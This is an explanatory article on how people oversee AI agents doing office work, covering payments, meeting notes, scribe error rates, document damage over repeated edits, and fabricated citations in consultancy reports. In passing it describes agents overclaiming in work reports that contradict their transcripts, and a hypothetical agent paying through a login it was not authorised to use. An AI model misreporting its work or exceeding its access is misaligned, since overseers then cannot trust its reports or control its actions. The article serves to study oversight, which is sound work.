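# Human oversight of AI agents doing office work: what monitoring can and cannot show

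## What is delegated to AI agents and what it means to check it

Human oversight of AI agents means following what an AI system does on someone's behalf, judging it, and stopping or correcting it in time. Language models at first only answered text with text, and a person who disliked the answer could ignore it. Developers have since connected the models to email, spreadsheets, calendars and payment systems, so a model's output can take effect before anyone has read it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that the central question is therefore now whether a system can carry out delegated work over time, keep to the user's intentions and the institution's rules, and leave a record from which someone can reconstruct events.

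An *AI agent* is an AI model with tools through which it can act. An agent in the finance department of a medium-sized company might read the emails that suppliers send to a shared mailbox, draft the monthly spending report and schedule payments. Each action it takes through a tool, such as opening an attached invoice or scheduling a payment of €4,200, is a *tool call*. The agent's messages, its tool calls and their results form the *transcript* of the job. When it finishes, the agent writes a *work report*, stating for example how many invoices it read, how many payments it scheduled and how many items it set aside as doubtful. A *log* is a record that software, such as the bank's system or the mail server, stores as the actions happen, rather than an account the agent writes of itself. If the work report lists 198 payments and the bank's log lists 201, the log is the better evidence. Agents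 sometimes overclaim, which means that a work report contradicts the agent's own transcript.

*Monitoring* is the continuous collection and review of what deployed agents do. A monitoring system might send an alert whenever a payment goes to a bank account the company has never used. An *audit* comes later and measures the work, or the controls around it, against a stated standard. An accountant might sample forty of last quarter's payments and compare each with its invoice and purchase order. The *provider*, the firm that supplies the model or product, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, may each hold only some of the records needed for such a check.

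The model is only one part of what needs checking. Zhu and Cai treat an agent as a model inside a "harness", the surrounding software that handles memory, tools, passwords, spending limits and requests for approval. The harness contains most of the means of oversight, so two companies running the same model can have very different chances of noticing a bad payment.

### What is on sale in late 2026

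OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026, only for Pro subscribers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help OpenAI learn how people use it. On December 2 the company extended Dots to the cheaper Plus plan. A Dot takes on standing responsibilities and works while the user is away. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that the price of a television the user bought a few weeks earlier has dropped by $300, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves, so nearly all of the work is done before the user sees any of it.

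Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords, as Ortiz reported. Users in the United States approve purchases made by Dots through ChatGPT Wallet. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses and that help in live meetings is also in development. OpenAI switches Dots on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, so employers have them even if they never decided to adopt them.

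Meta sells a competing agent called Muse. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the wider release of Dots as part of that competition.

Claude Tag, which Anthropic released in June 2026, works inside the workplace chat program Slack. An employee gives it a task in a channel, and it splits the task into stages, works through them and posts the result. According to *Anthropic launches Claude Tag* (Nolan, 2026), everyone in the channel can watch the agent and redirect it, and administrators decide which tools, information and memories it may use in each channel. For sensitive matters such as personnel data, Anthropic suggests using a direct message instead. This protects confidentiality, but it also prevents colleagues from watching the agent handle data for which oversight is important. Claude Tag also does some checking itself, approving and incorporating 65% of the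 code changes that Anthropic's product team submits.

With other products, the deployer sets more of the rules. Companies that use OpenAI's workspace agents can require an agent to get permission before it edits a spreadsheet, sends an email or adds a calendar event. The analytics include how many runs an agent has completed and how many people use it. These figures help with budgeting but show almost nothing about whether the runs went well. Each company that uses Presence, OpenAI's product for customer service and internal requests, defines what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person takes over.

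How much checking an agent's work needs depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures the share of results at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at that time managed 2.5%. That figure is more than a year old, and whole freelance projects are probably harder than sorting invoices, so it does not show how often agents would succeed in a finance department today. At a 2.5% success rate, a sensible buyer would redo everything, while at 99% spot checks might be enough. Rates in between are more awkward. An agent that succeeded on four projects in ten would be well worth using, but the buyer would have to check each project to find out whether it had succeeded.

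### Five roles for the person

How much a person can find out about an agent's work depends partly on the role the product's designers have given them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to run without the user's involvement, and distinguishes five levels by the user's role.

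| Role of the user | Who does the work | What the person sees | How the person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The person, with help from the agent on request | All of it, as it is the person's own work | The agent takes no action without the person's say |
| Collaborator | Both, in parallel | The plan, the shared draft, progress and obstacles | Edit the plan, take over any task |
| Consultant | The agent, which asks for advice along the way | The plan, the growing draft, the agent's questions | Comment, pause, request changes; perhaps no direct takeover |
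| Approver | The agent, except where it cannot proceed alone | The plan, for information, and requests for passwords or sign-off | Say yes or no, or supply what is missing |
| Observer | The agent | Activity logs | An emergency off-switch |

In the finance department, a manager acting as a collaborator might read the disputed invoices and leave the routine ones to the agent. A manager acting as a consultant would answer the agent's questions about how to group the spending. An approver would decide whether to allow payments above some limit, and an observer would have a log of the agent's actions and a switch to stop it.

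The essay argues mainly that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. Designers can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow job. Users lose the most sight of the work when their role changes from consultant to approver, because the agent then contacts them only when it hits an obstacle or reaches an action that counts as consequential. Users can list some of those actions in advance, but the essay leaves open how an agent could reliably recognise the rest. It also leaves open how to keep users from approving requests without checking them, which becomes more likely as requests multiply (approval fatigue).

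Real products mix levels. A Dot's user is an approver for purchases but close to an observer while the Dot monitors the internet bill. A person can also gradually move down the table without any change in the software. For example, a consultant who stops reading the drafts sees about as much as an observer.

Zhu and Cai object to any single scale of autonomy. They argue that a stronger model, richer software around it, a longer-running task and access to more consequential systems are four separate changes, and that one scale hides which of them has occurred. They ask instead what the agent has authority to change, how long its goals and credentials persist, and how directly its actions affect live systems. The objection is fair, but the two schemes mostly serve different purposes, since the five roles describe what a person can notice and Zhu and Cai's dimensions describe how much it matters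 if the person notices nothing. An agent that can only read the supplier mailbox may not need much more than an observer, but one that can pay suppliers does.

### Four questions about one payment

Suppose the finance agent has scheduled a €4,200 payment to a packaging supplier. The manager can ask what the agent did, whether it was allowed to do it, whether the result was correct, and whether it was what the manager wanted. Answering each question requires a different kind of evidence.

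To find out what the agent did, the manager can check the bank's log for the amount, account and date of the payment, and the transcript for the email and invoice that came before it. Of the questions about an agent's work, this is the one software handles best, because a tool call to a well-defined service names an operation and its details in a fixed form that the service can check and store. But logs record only actions, so if the supplier sent a second email with a correction and the agent never opened it, the manager will find no record of that.

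*Was it allowed?* To answer this, the manager needs the rules as well as the record. Say the company lets the agent pay up to €5,000 without asking, but requires a phone call to the supplier whenever bank details change. The payment was under the limit and the software let it through, but that doesn't show whether the details had changed or whether anyone phoned. Zhu and Cai point out that in tests of tool use, an exact match between an agent's call and the reference answer does not show that the agent had authorisation or that the desired end state was reached.

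Whether the result was correct depends on facts outside the transcript. The boxes may never have arrived, or the invoice may duplicate one that a colleague paid in March. To check the spending report, someone has to compare its figures with the ledger.

The payment can be on record, within the rules and correct to the cent, and still not be what the manager wanted. Perhaps the manager meant to hold back all payments to this supplier until a dispute over damaged goods was settled, but had mentioned it only to a colleague. A reviewer could not have learned this from any log, because it was never recorded in the system.

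An agent can also get the right result by improper means. For example, it might pay the right supplier the right sum using a login it wasn't authorized to use. A check of results alone would pass that payment and miss the unauthorized login.

Research has not covered the four questions equally. Zhu and Cai conclude that the evidence for what agents can now operate is more convincing than the evidence that they finish the job, recover from errors, stay within their authority or can be independently verified. They call work verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own narrative can confirm its success, its compliance with policy and its important side effects. By that standard, an agent's report of its work cannot settle any of the four questions on its own. Their review covers selected representative studies, not the whole field, so their conclusion about the evidence is an informed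 judgement rather than a measurement.

Much of the best evidence also comes from programming. Software engineering dominated the use of Anthropic's agents when the company studied it in early 2026, and other sectors barely appeared, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Agents have since spread to other work, but the research is still weighted towards programming, and code is unusually easy to check. Programmers can run automated tests on it and see every changed line, whereas a spending report comes with no tests. Success rates for checking code therefore probably overstate how well the same methods would work in an office, especially for judging whether the result was correct.

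### Supervision as a job of its own

Anthropic has published figures on how much work it would take to check its own employees' agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents, which employees run themselves, worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026), this reading would take 12 hours a week in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

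The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so the finance figure corresponds to about 645,000 words per person per week. Nobody needs to read all of that, so in this respect the figure overstates the burden. But reading the output would at best tell an accountant what the agent did. To check the work, the accountant would also have to open the invoices and call the suppliers.

Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which means building tools that show what the agents are doing and monitoring the agents. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that this work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude, Anthropic's model. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) dates the rise to the roughly six months between fall 2025 and spring 2026.

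The direction of the change is believable, but the 22% figure is not much use for estimating how much time an ordinary company would spend on supervision. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that an automated classifier sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries. It counted monitoring and dashboards as meta-work, but also writing reusable instructions for Claude, plans for other agents, and documentation of working methods, so a good part of the 22% is preparation rather than checking. The measure also leaves out a manager who reads a finished report and signs it off, since that involves no session. Park also points out that Anthropic makes the product, released only aggregate numbers, and tripled in size within a year.

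The same study found that agents in interactive sessions spend about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck, which makes careful checking look like delay. Hochstein observes that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The agents are also bad at indicating which of their requests are urgent. One engineer compared them to someone who asks for help opening a juice box with as much alarm as someone with a bleeding finger. Some employees have another agent triage the requests.

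## Meetings and decisions without the responsible person present

A busy person can save hours by skipping a meeting and reading an agent's notes afterwards. The notes can also help with oversight. In the packaging supplier example, the manager had mentioned the dispute over damaged goods only to a colleague, so no reviewer could have found it. If they had discussed it on a call where an agent was taking notes, reviewers would have had a record. But a manager who missed the call can't check the notes against their own memory of it.

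### Agents that join the call

Anthropic began rolling out Claude Meetings, a beta feature for business customers, on November 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude joins Google Meet calls as a visible participant, takes notes, answers questions, and builds documents, whiteboards and slides. According to a Hungarian news report, HWSW's *Itt a meetingek eminens résztvevője, a Claude Meetings* (2026), the main novelty is that Claude starts working on tasks while people are still discussing them.

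Claude posts a notice in the chat when it joins a meeting. *Anthropic launches Claude Meetings for live video calls* (Sugue, 2026) reports that Claude keeps a transcript, a summary and descriptions of what was on screen, but no audio. Afterwards, invited colleagues get an email linking to these records and to a list of action items. *Claude Meetings Brings Live AI Help to Google Meet* (Blake, 2026) reports that these colleagues can also question Claude about past meetings, and that users can set it to join calls automatically.

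Claude needs each person's permission to use their connected tools, but it asks only the first time, so agreeing to one harmless lookup also covers later meetings. By default, Claude stays out of calls that include outside guests, but an administrator can let it remain. Its notes then include the guests' remarks, but the page with the notes stays inside the organisation. A supplier whose remark Claude recorded incorrectly would not see the mistake unless someone sent them the notes.

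Zoom's agent, ZoomMate, does most of its work after the call. Techzine reports that it looks up information in connected business systems, creates follow-up tasks, updates customer files and schedules appointments without human intervention. Zoom promises in its documentation that the agent respects a company's access controls and permissions. These limit which files the agent may change, but they don't ensure that the files accurately record what a customer said.

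### From speech to action

Suppose the manager missed a call in which a colleague said of the packaging supplier, "We could hold their invoices until the boxes are sorted out, unless they've already sent replacements."

The software first turns this speech into a transcript, which leaves out tone and hesitation. It may also mishear a word or credit it to the wrong person. Everyone on the call heard the colleague, but they are busy talking and probably not reading along. Later they can check the transcript only against their memories, unless there is a recording. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about meeting audio recap* warns that recaps may be inaccurate or leave out key information, and suggests checking them against the original recording or the transcript. Claude Meetings keeps no audio, which is better for privacy but makes the transcript the earliest surviving evidence unless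 someone records the call separately.

A transcript also leaves out whatever people showed without describing it. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, note-taking software left out less from simulated conversations about patients' medicines when it had video as well as sound. It still got 46 of 2,160 items wrong, and for one patient with a prawn allergy it recorded no known allergies. Claude's screen descriptions should help in the same way, but they are the model's account of the screen, so a misread figure on a slide would be hard to catch later.

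Mistakes made before transcription can also end up in the notes. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated clinic visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One note-taking product repeated 11 of them in the clinical note, and another repeated 12. The first product repeated eight of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, and the second repeated all ten. They repeated only three and two, respectively, of the ten errors in interpreting the clinician's words. The likely reason is that the software could also use the clinician's own words but had only the interpreter's version of the patient's. If so, errors are much easier to correct while a second, independent version of the same fact exists.

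The next step, summarising the transcript, requires judgement. *For the record*, a review of such software in dentistry and wider healthcare, contrasts transcription, which has to be faithful to what people said, with writing a record, which means deciding what matters and what is safe to leave out. The summary of the call might read, "The team agreed to hold payments to the packaging supplier." This turns the suggestion into an agreement and omits the condition about replacements. Colleagues who were on the call could notice these errors if they read the summary, but the absent manager would have to read the transcript, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

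Another AI model could compare the summary with the transcript. In tests reported in *DIAL-SUMMER (2026)*, GPT-5, a 2025 model, was good at detecting when a dialogue summary left out a turn or distorted someone's viewpoint, and somewhat less good at detecting remarks credited to the wrong speaker. But a checker that has only the transcript can't detect errors in the transcript itself.

The software uses the summary to draw up a list of tasks, such as "Suspend payments to packaging supplier." A task usually has an owner and a deadline but nowhere to record doubts. A bookkeeper who received this task might ask whether the manager meant it. An agent might ask too, but it has little reason to if the instruction is clear and within its permissions.

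Finally, the finance agent cancels the €4,200 payment and emails the supplier. The bank's log shows the cancellation, and the agent's transcript contains a valid instruction for it. A reviewer who looked only at these two records would find nothing wrong. The first person to notice might be the supplier, who sent replacement boxes last week. The company could trace the cause only if its systems link the cancellation to the task, the task to the summary, and the summary to the passage in the meeting transcript.

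### How often the notes are wrong

The most useful measurements come from clinics, where doctors use "AI scribes", software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis graded 356 draft notes from their own consultations. They found omissions in 18% of the notes, invented content in 11.5%, and material wrongly included or credited to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of the notes, they found an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft assigned a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. Another changed an instruction to continue a medicine under certain conditions to "take for one month", dropping the conditions much as the summary of the call dropped the one about replacement boxes.

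Rates measured per sentence look far lower. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study in which Asgari and colleagues found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and judged 44% of those inventions clinically significant. The two results are closer than they seem. If a note has 20 sentences and errors fall independently, the chance of at least one invention is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. A vendor could therefore advertise 98.5% accuracy per sentence when about a quarter of its notes contain invented content.

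Omissions are probably a bigger problem than invented remarks for someone who was absent, because an invented remark may look odd enough to prompt a question, while an omission leaves nothing in the summary to notice. Omissions are also common. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* reports them in all six products tested.

In Taylor and colleagues' data, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of 960 notes untouched. They may still have read the untouched notes, since 68% of the graded notes had no faults. But individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed, probably reflecting specialty and personal habit as well as the quality of the drafts.

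These figures apply only loosely to office meetings. The notes at Davis date from July and August 2024, and the software has improved since, but a consultation usually has fewer speakers than a project meeting. The doctors had also been in the room, and typically graded a note within about four hours, so they were unusually well placed to find mistakes.

### What social workers reported

Social workers have used the same kind of software in highly sensitive conversations. *Scribe and Prejudice*, a February 2026 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, draws on 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 councils in England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, presented the results in a webinar, and CELCIS published the transcript as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

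Most interviewees said they saved time, from two or three minutes here and there to half the time they spent on documents. Some were working normal hours for the first time in years. Many felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to type.

Nearly all the enthusiasts had also seen errors. In the most serious case, the software added signs of suicidal thoughts to the record of a conversation in which nobody had mentioned them. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before it reached the council's system. Other records named the wrong people, or contained remarks about pets and the weather where the social worker wanted an account of how the parents' arguments were distressing a child.

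In a commentary on the study, CASCAIDr (2026) explains that the products' design makes the social worker the safeguard, since nothing goes forward until they have signed off the text. In practice, some interviewees checked the text line by line and saved no time, while others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted it into the council's system. None of them thought that errors had survived in their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in the records of colleagues, who presumably also thought their own records were accurate.

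Managers' checks don't necessarily close this gap. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that staff there must edit every note, and that managers check that records are personal to the child and don't look as if AI wrote them. Impersonal records are a problem, and one interviewee called the software's language about children "horrific". But a well-worded record can still contain an invented fact, and if the record doesn't look AI-written, later readers have less reason to suspect one. The institute wants AI-generated records to be easy to identify.

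Councils also disagree about where workers may use the software. Some ban it from legally required assessments, while others allow or encourage it there if a worker reviews the text and the person has agreed. Some police forces prohibit it in joint meetings.

Interviews like these are good evidence that a type of error occurs and that people check for it in different ways. They can't be used to estimate an error rate, because nobody compared the records with what people had said. Bruff said it was hard to know how frequent the errors are, since councils mostly measure time saved. In *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), Imogen Parker, an associate director of the institute, adds that councils have no detailed comparison of the products' accuracy, and that a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries would be harder to notice than a false statement.

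Because the social workers had been present, they knew that nobody had mentioned suicide. An absent manager with only the record would have had good reason to act on the passage rather than delete it.

### Doubles that speak for someone

Some executives go further and let an agent speak for them. Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained a chatbot on his interviews, writing and internal messages, and gave his more than 1,000 employees access so they could consult it before coming to him. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) also describes how the marketing chief of Wasabi, a cloud storage company, "presented" at a board meeting through a video of his avatar.

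These two doubles raise different problems. A video is much like a recorded speech, and if the executive approved the script, he has vouched for every word. The chatbot writes new answers all day, so an employee who acts on one may sincerely believe that Allaire supports a plan he has never heard of. Allaire could find out by reading the conversations, but that would take up the time the chatbot was meant to save.

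Standing in for someone in a live discussion is harder because the agent must also recognise when to speak. Khan, Kirstein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Speak for Me*, using recordings of 137 staged meetings in which four people design a remote control. They treated one participant as absent, built a profile of that person from the first 60% of each meeting, and replayed the rest to measure whether an agent would make the points the person had made. An agent that worked from the transcript and ordinary instructions stayed silent at 51.4% of the moments when it should have spoken. The researchers' own system, which keeps a running record of the topic, decisions, open questions, people's positions and whose turn it is to speak, stayed silent at 2.5% of them.

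The more talkative agent made the right point in time in 52.2% of cases, double the previous 26.1%, but the absent person would still have lost nearly half of their contributions. This agent could also be more misleading. Colleagues can see that a silent agent isn't contributing, but they may assume that one that speaks at almost every opportunity has covered the absent person's views. Invented content was rare, at 0.6%. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model by now, and newer ones might do better. The researchers replayed fixed recordings, so they couldn't observe how a real meeting would have changed in response to the agent's comments.

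### Decisions and the reasons given for them

A reader can check meeting notes against a recording, if there is one. A recommendation has no equivalent to check it against, so people tend to judge it by the reasons given with it.

Company boards mostly use AI to summarise papers and tidy up minutes, according to *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026), but some have reportedly used it to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. Lloyds Banking Group was the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Executives and directors reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse issues before meetings. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has appointed an AI, SKAI, as a voting board member. The fund's chief executive says SKAI voted on every item at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaks the law,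 but SKAI remains on the board as a pilot.

In a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs, 49% of directors said their board was actively reviewing which decisions people should keep making. Board Intelligence, which ran the survey, sells AI software to boards, so its respondents may be more interested in AI than most directors.

How much directors can see depends on how much of the decision they delegate to the agent. If the agent ranks ten possible acquisitions, directors can still see all ten, though busy directors may look only at the top three. If it recommends only one, they may not see the alternatives. If it makes the decision itself, they might not look at its reasoning until something goes wrong.

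Even then, the reasoning may not explain the choice. At one company that Birchall describes, a director asks AI to argue against every deal. This is a sensible use, but the AI opposes each deal because the director told it to, not because of the arguments it gives. A model that can argue well for an assigned conclusion can also argue well for one it reached some other way. Suppose the finance agent ranks one of three packaging suppliers first, citing reliable deliveries. The delivery figures may be correct and the reason a good one, even if the agent favoured that supplier because its offer was the first file in the folder. A reviewer who checked the reason against the figures would approve the ranking.

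The company could investigate by changing one thing at a time and running the ranking again. It could first reorder the offers, then restore the order and worsen the first supplier's delivery record. If the ranking changes with the order of the offers but not with the delivery record, reliable delivery was not the real cause. The company would need to repeat each run because an agent's answers vary somewhat by chance. It would also learn only about the causes it thought to test.

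Mark Freebairn, who heads the board practice at the recruitment firm Odgers, has a more basic worry about how directors can test whether what an algorithm tells them is right. Changing an agent's inputs to check the reason it gives doesn't settle this, since the agent can act on that reason and still choose badly. Freebairn also sees a risk of groupthink. If every director prepares from the same AI summary, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may all have missed the same thing. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, is more positive. She argues that AI removes emotion and bias and can challenge a director who seems to be deciding against the facts. AI may well provide that challenge, but it is much harder to establish that it removes emotion and bias, especially from its own explanations. McEnteggart also notes that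 a bot can't be held personally responsible in law, so the directors remain answerable for the choice whether or not they understand how the AI made it.

### What people gain by delegating

Without an agent, a meeting's notes are often taken by a tired colleague, or not at all. Parker accepts that, despite the errors, responsible use of the software may produce records as good as or better than an overworked social worker's own. Some of Morgan's staff said that taking notes by hand had taken up 30 to 40% of their time in some complex meetings. Without a measured comparison, it is unclear which kind of record contains more errors, but people clearly value being able to listen.

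Colleagues who miss a meeting also benefit, because they can search the transcript and ask about the part that concerns them instead of depending on what someone remembers to tell them. Shawn DuBravac, who runs the advisory firm Avrio Institute and sends agents to meetings, told Quartz that a searchable memory had been very useful to his firm. But he also finds that agents are better at understanding what people said than why they said it, which they do badly. Allaire's employees, most of whom could never get an hour with him, can try out an idea on an AI trained to respond as he would. But when Lou Shipley, who teaches at Harvard Business School, offered students meetings with his AI double, he found that "they actually want to meet me."

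A company can keep most of these benefits without leaving the whole meeting to software. Kishore Bitra, who leads collaboration engineering for the City of Baltimore, would allow agents to stand in at status updates and briefings, but not at performance reviews, disciplinary meetings or discussions of high-risk strategy. Chris Sorensen, who runs two sales-software companies, finds that agents work well when three or four members of a team skip a call and perhaps one attends. The person who attends can read the task list before any agent acts on it. In the packaging supplier case, that person would remember that holding the invoices had only been a suggestion.

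## Documents and reports written by agents

When an agent drafts a report alone, managers have no colleague to ask about the work, so most check the report by reading it. Reading catches clumsy wording and implausible claims but often misses errors that look plausible.

Suppose the finance agent leaves a courier's invoice for €6,300 out of its monthly spending report. It also gives packaging costs as €42,800, although the ledger has €48,200, and writes that the packaging supplier's contract allows a 3% price rise in January, when the contract allows one only after two years. The table still adds up, because the agent calculated the total from its own rows, and nothing in it shows that an invoice is missing. The manager could spot the wrong packaging figure only by remembering the right one, and the mistake about the contract only by opening the contract. People are less likely to open it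 when the report looks polished.

### Damage over many edits

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers published DELEGATE-52, a test of how well AI models preserve a document when they edit it repeatedly without anyone checking between steps. It covers 52 professional fields, including accounting, programming, crystallography and music notation. The researchers tested 19 models.

Researchers normally score an edit by comparing it with a correct version, but experts would need a very long time to write one for every step in 52 fields. The Microsoft team instead paired each instruction with another that reverses it. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in the original order. If it makes no mistakes, it ends up with the original document. Software written for each field breaks the original and returned documents into parts, such as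 ledger entries, and scores how closely their content matches.

Each round trip takes two interactions, and the main test runs ten round trips in a row. The model makes each edit in a new session, with no memory of earlier edits. The documents are 3,000 to 5,000 tokens long (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). The model also receives distractor files, which it doesn't need for the task.

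After 20 interactions, three then-leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The damage varied greatly by field. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* puts it at 19–34% for strong models overall, but less than 1% for Python programs. Models generally did better on repetitive, structured files than on ordinary prose.

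The researchers also varied the conditions. These are GPT-5.4's scores, where 100% would mean that the document came back intact:

| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Main test without distractor files | 94.7% | 77.8% |
| Main test with tools for running code and handling files | 89.2% | 68.3% |
| Separate size test, 1,000-token documents | 97.3% | 91.4% |
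| Separate size test, 10,000-token documents | 90.1% | 59.9% |

Distractor files had little effect over one or two edits, but by the end of the series they lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than six points. A company that tried out an agent on only one or two edits would have missed this. Large documents were also damaged more as the edits went on. All four models tested with tools did worse with them than without, which is surprising, since running code should be a safer way to sort a ledger than retyping it. GPT-5.4 kept more than 85% of the content when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times, but only about 67% when the edits varied, as they would in most offices.

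The scores may somewhat overstate how well the models performed. The researchers used a model to review a large sample of the edits, and it classified about one in six as carrying out only part of the instruction. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse. On the other hand, Microsoft describes the test as a stress test with simplified software around the models, and argues that commercial products can reduce the damage through repeated verification and specialised tools. Microsoft sells such products and gives no figures for how much they help, but the objection is reasonable because the researchers didn't test a process in which a company checks the document after every edit.

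Newer models have also replaced all three leading ones. GPT-4o scored 14.7% on the test and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%, so the best current models would probably score higher still. The 25% figure is good evidence that damage can build up unnoticed, but not an estimate of today's error rate.

### Small losses and sudden failures

Small error rates add up over repeated edits, much as they do over the sentences of a clinical note. If each edit leaves 98.5% of the content intact, about 74% remains intact after 20 edits (0.985²⁰), which is close to the leading models' average.

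This calculation assumes that every edit damages the same share of what is left and that no later edit repairs an earlier mistake. The real losses were less regular. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in its first round trip. At that rate it would have finished at about 56%, but its losses slowed and it finished at 71.5%.

The errors also came in bursts. Models returned the document almost perfectly in some rounds, then lost ten points or more in a single round. These large drops accounted for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss, and 55% of its runs had at least one. Stronger models had fewer large drops, and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

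When a manager should check depends on whether damage is steady or sudden. Suppose that each edit has a 5% chance of ruining 30% of the document and otherwise does no harm. The average after 20 edits is again 74%, but about 36% of documents are undamaged, while the rest keep only 59% of their content on average. A manager who carefully checks the first edit will find nothing wrong 95% of the time and will learn very little about the next 19. Checking almost any finished document would reveal steady damage, but to catch sudden failures the manager has to check each document, ideally after each major edit, while it is still easy to go back to the previous version.

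The kind of damage changes as models improve. With the weakest models, most of the damage was deleted content, and a reader might notice that a ten-page document had shrunk to seven. With the Claude 4.6 models, deletion explained only 22–27% of the damage, and the rest was content that was still there but wrong.

### Newer agents in Microsoft Word

More recent tests include newer models, but they mostly measure whether an agent makes a requested change correctly, not how much of a document survives a long series of changes. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight agents 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. The best, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 87.1%, while three people who did the same tasks averaged 82.8%. The other agents passed between 44.5% and 66.7%, so the choice of product makes a large difference.

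Every agent did worse on tasks that combined several edits than on single edits, and so did people. People's scores fell from 85.2% to 69.4%, while the best agent's fell from 87.5% to 84.4%. An agent's error rate can look alarming without a human error rate to compare it with.

Park and colleagues also show that a document can look right but be formatted incorrectly. One agent typed bullet characters in front of some lines instead of creating a list. The result looks much like a list, but Word doesn't treat it as one. If an agent types numbers the same way, they won't update when a colleague adds an item. Someone reading a printout couldn't detect this shortcut.

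Agents have more trouble when they must infer what the user wants. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested formatting changes in real Word documents. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 passed 62.9% of tasks when the instruction listed every change, and 40.7% when it had to infer the changes from the rest of the document. People passed only 50.0% and 34.0%, partly because one wrong attribute fails the task. Damage to the rest of the document is scored separately, which is sensible because an agent can make exactly the change the user asked for and still spoil something on another page.

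Longer tasks still seem harder for agents. In the *DocOps* test (July 2026), agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of a document over many dependent steps, and they repeatedly failed to preserve its structure. None of these tests shows how much content a current agent would damage over 20 edits in a real office.

### Reports with invented sources

An agent that writes a new report has no original text to damage, but it can still invent evidence. In October 2025 the consulting firm KPMG released a report on how companies were using AI agents. KPMG withdrew it in June 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and other organisations said that its claims about their use of AI were untrue (Constantin, 2026, *KPMG pulled its AI report*). GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text, analysed the report, including its 45 citations, and found fabrications and mangled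 references (Sherman, 2026, *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations*).

GPTZero attributes the errors in KPMG's report to AI, but it has a commercial interest in finding such cases. A reviewer can check a report's sources without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote it. UBS staff could tell that a claim about UBS was false because they knew what the bank did, and KPMG could have asked them before publication.

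Deloitte produced a healthcare report for a paying client, a Canadian provincial government that was trying to deal with a shortage of nurses and doctors. According to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025), the report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. A quick check would be misleading, because an official who looked up one of the researchers would find a real person, perhaps even one working on the right subject. To discover the problem, the official would have to look for the study itself or write to its supposed author.

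Errors like these can stay in published reports for a long time. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* describes several PwC reports, published between 2024 and 2026, with fabricated citations and fake footnotes. The story broke in July 2026, so any report from 2024 had been public for at least a year and a half. PwC meant the reports to attract consulting work in the Middle East, according to The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026).

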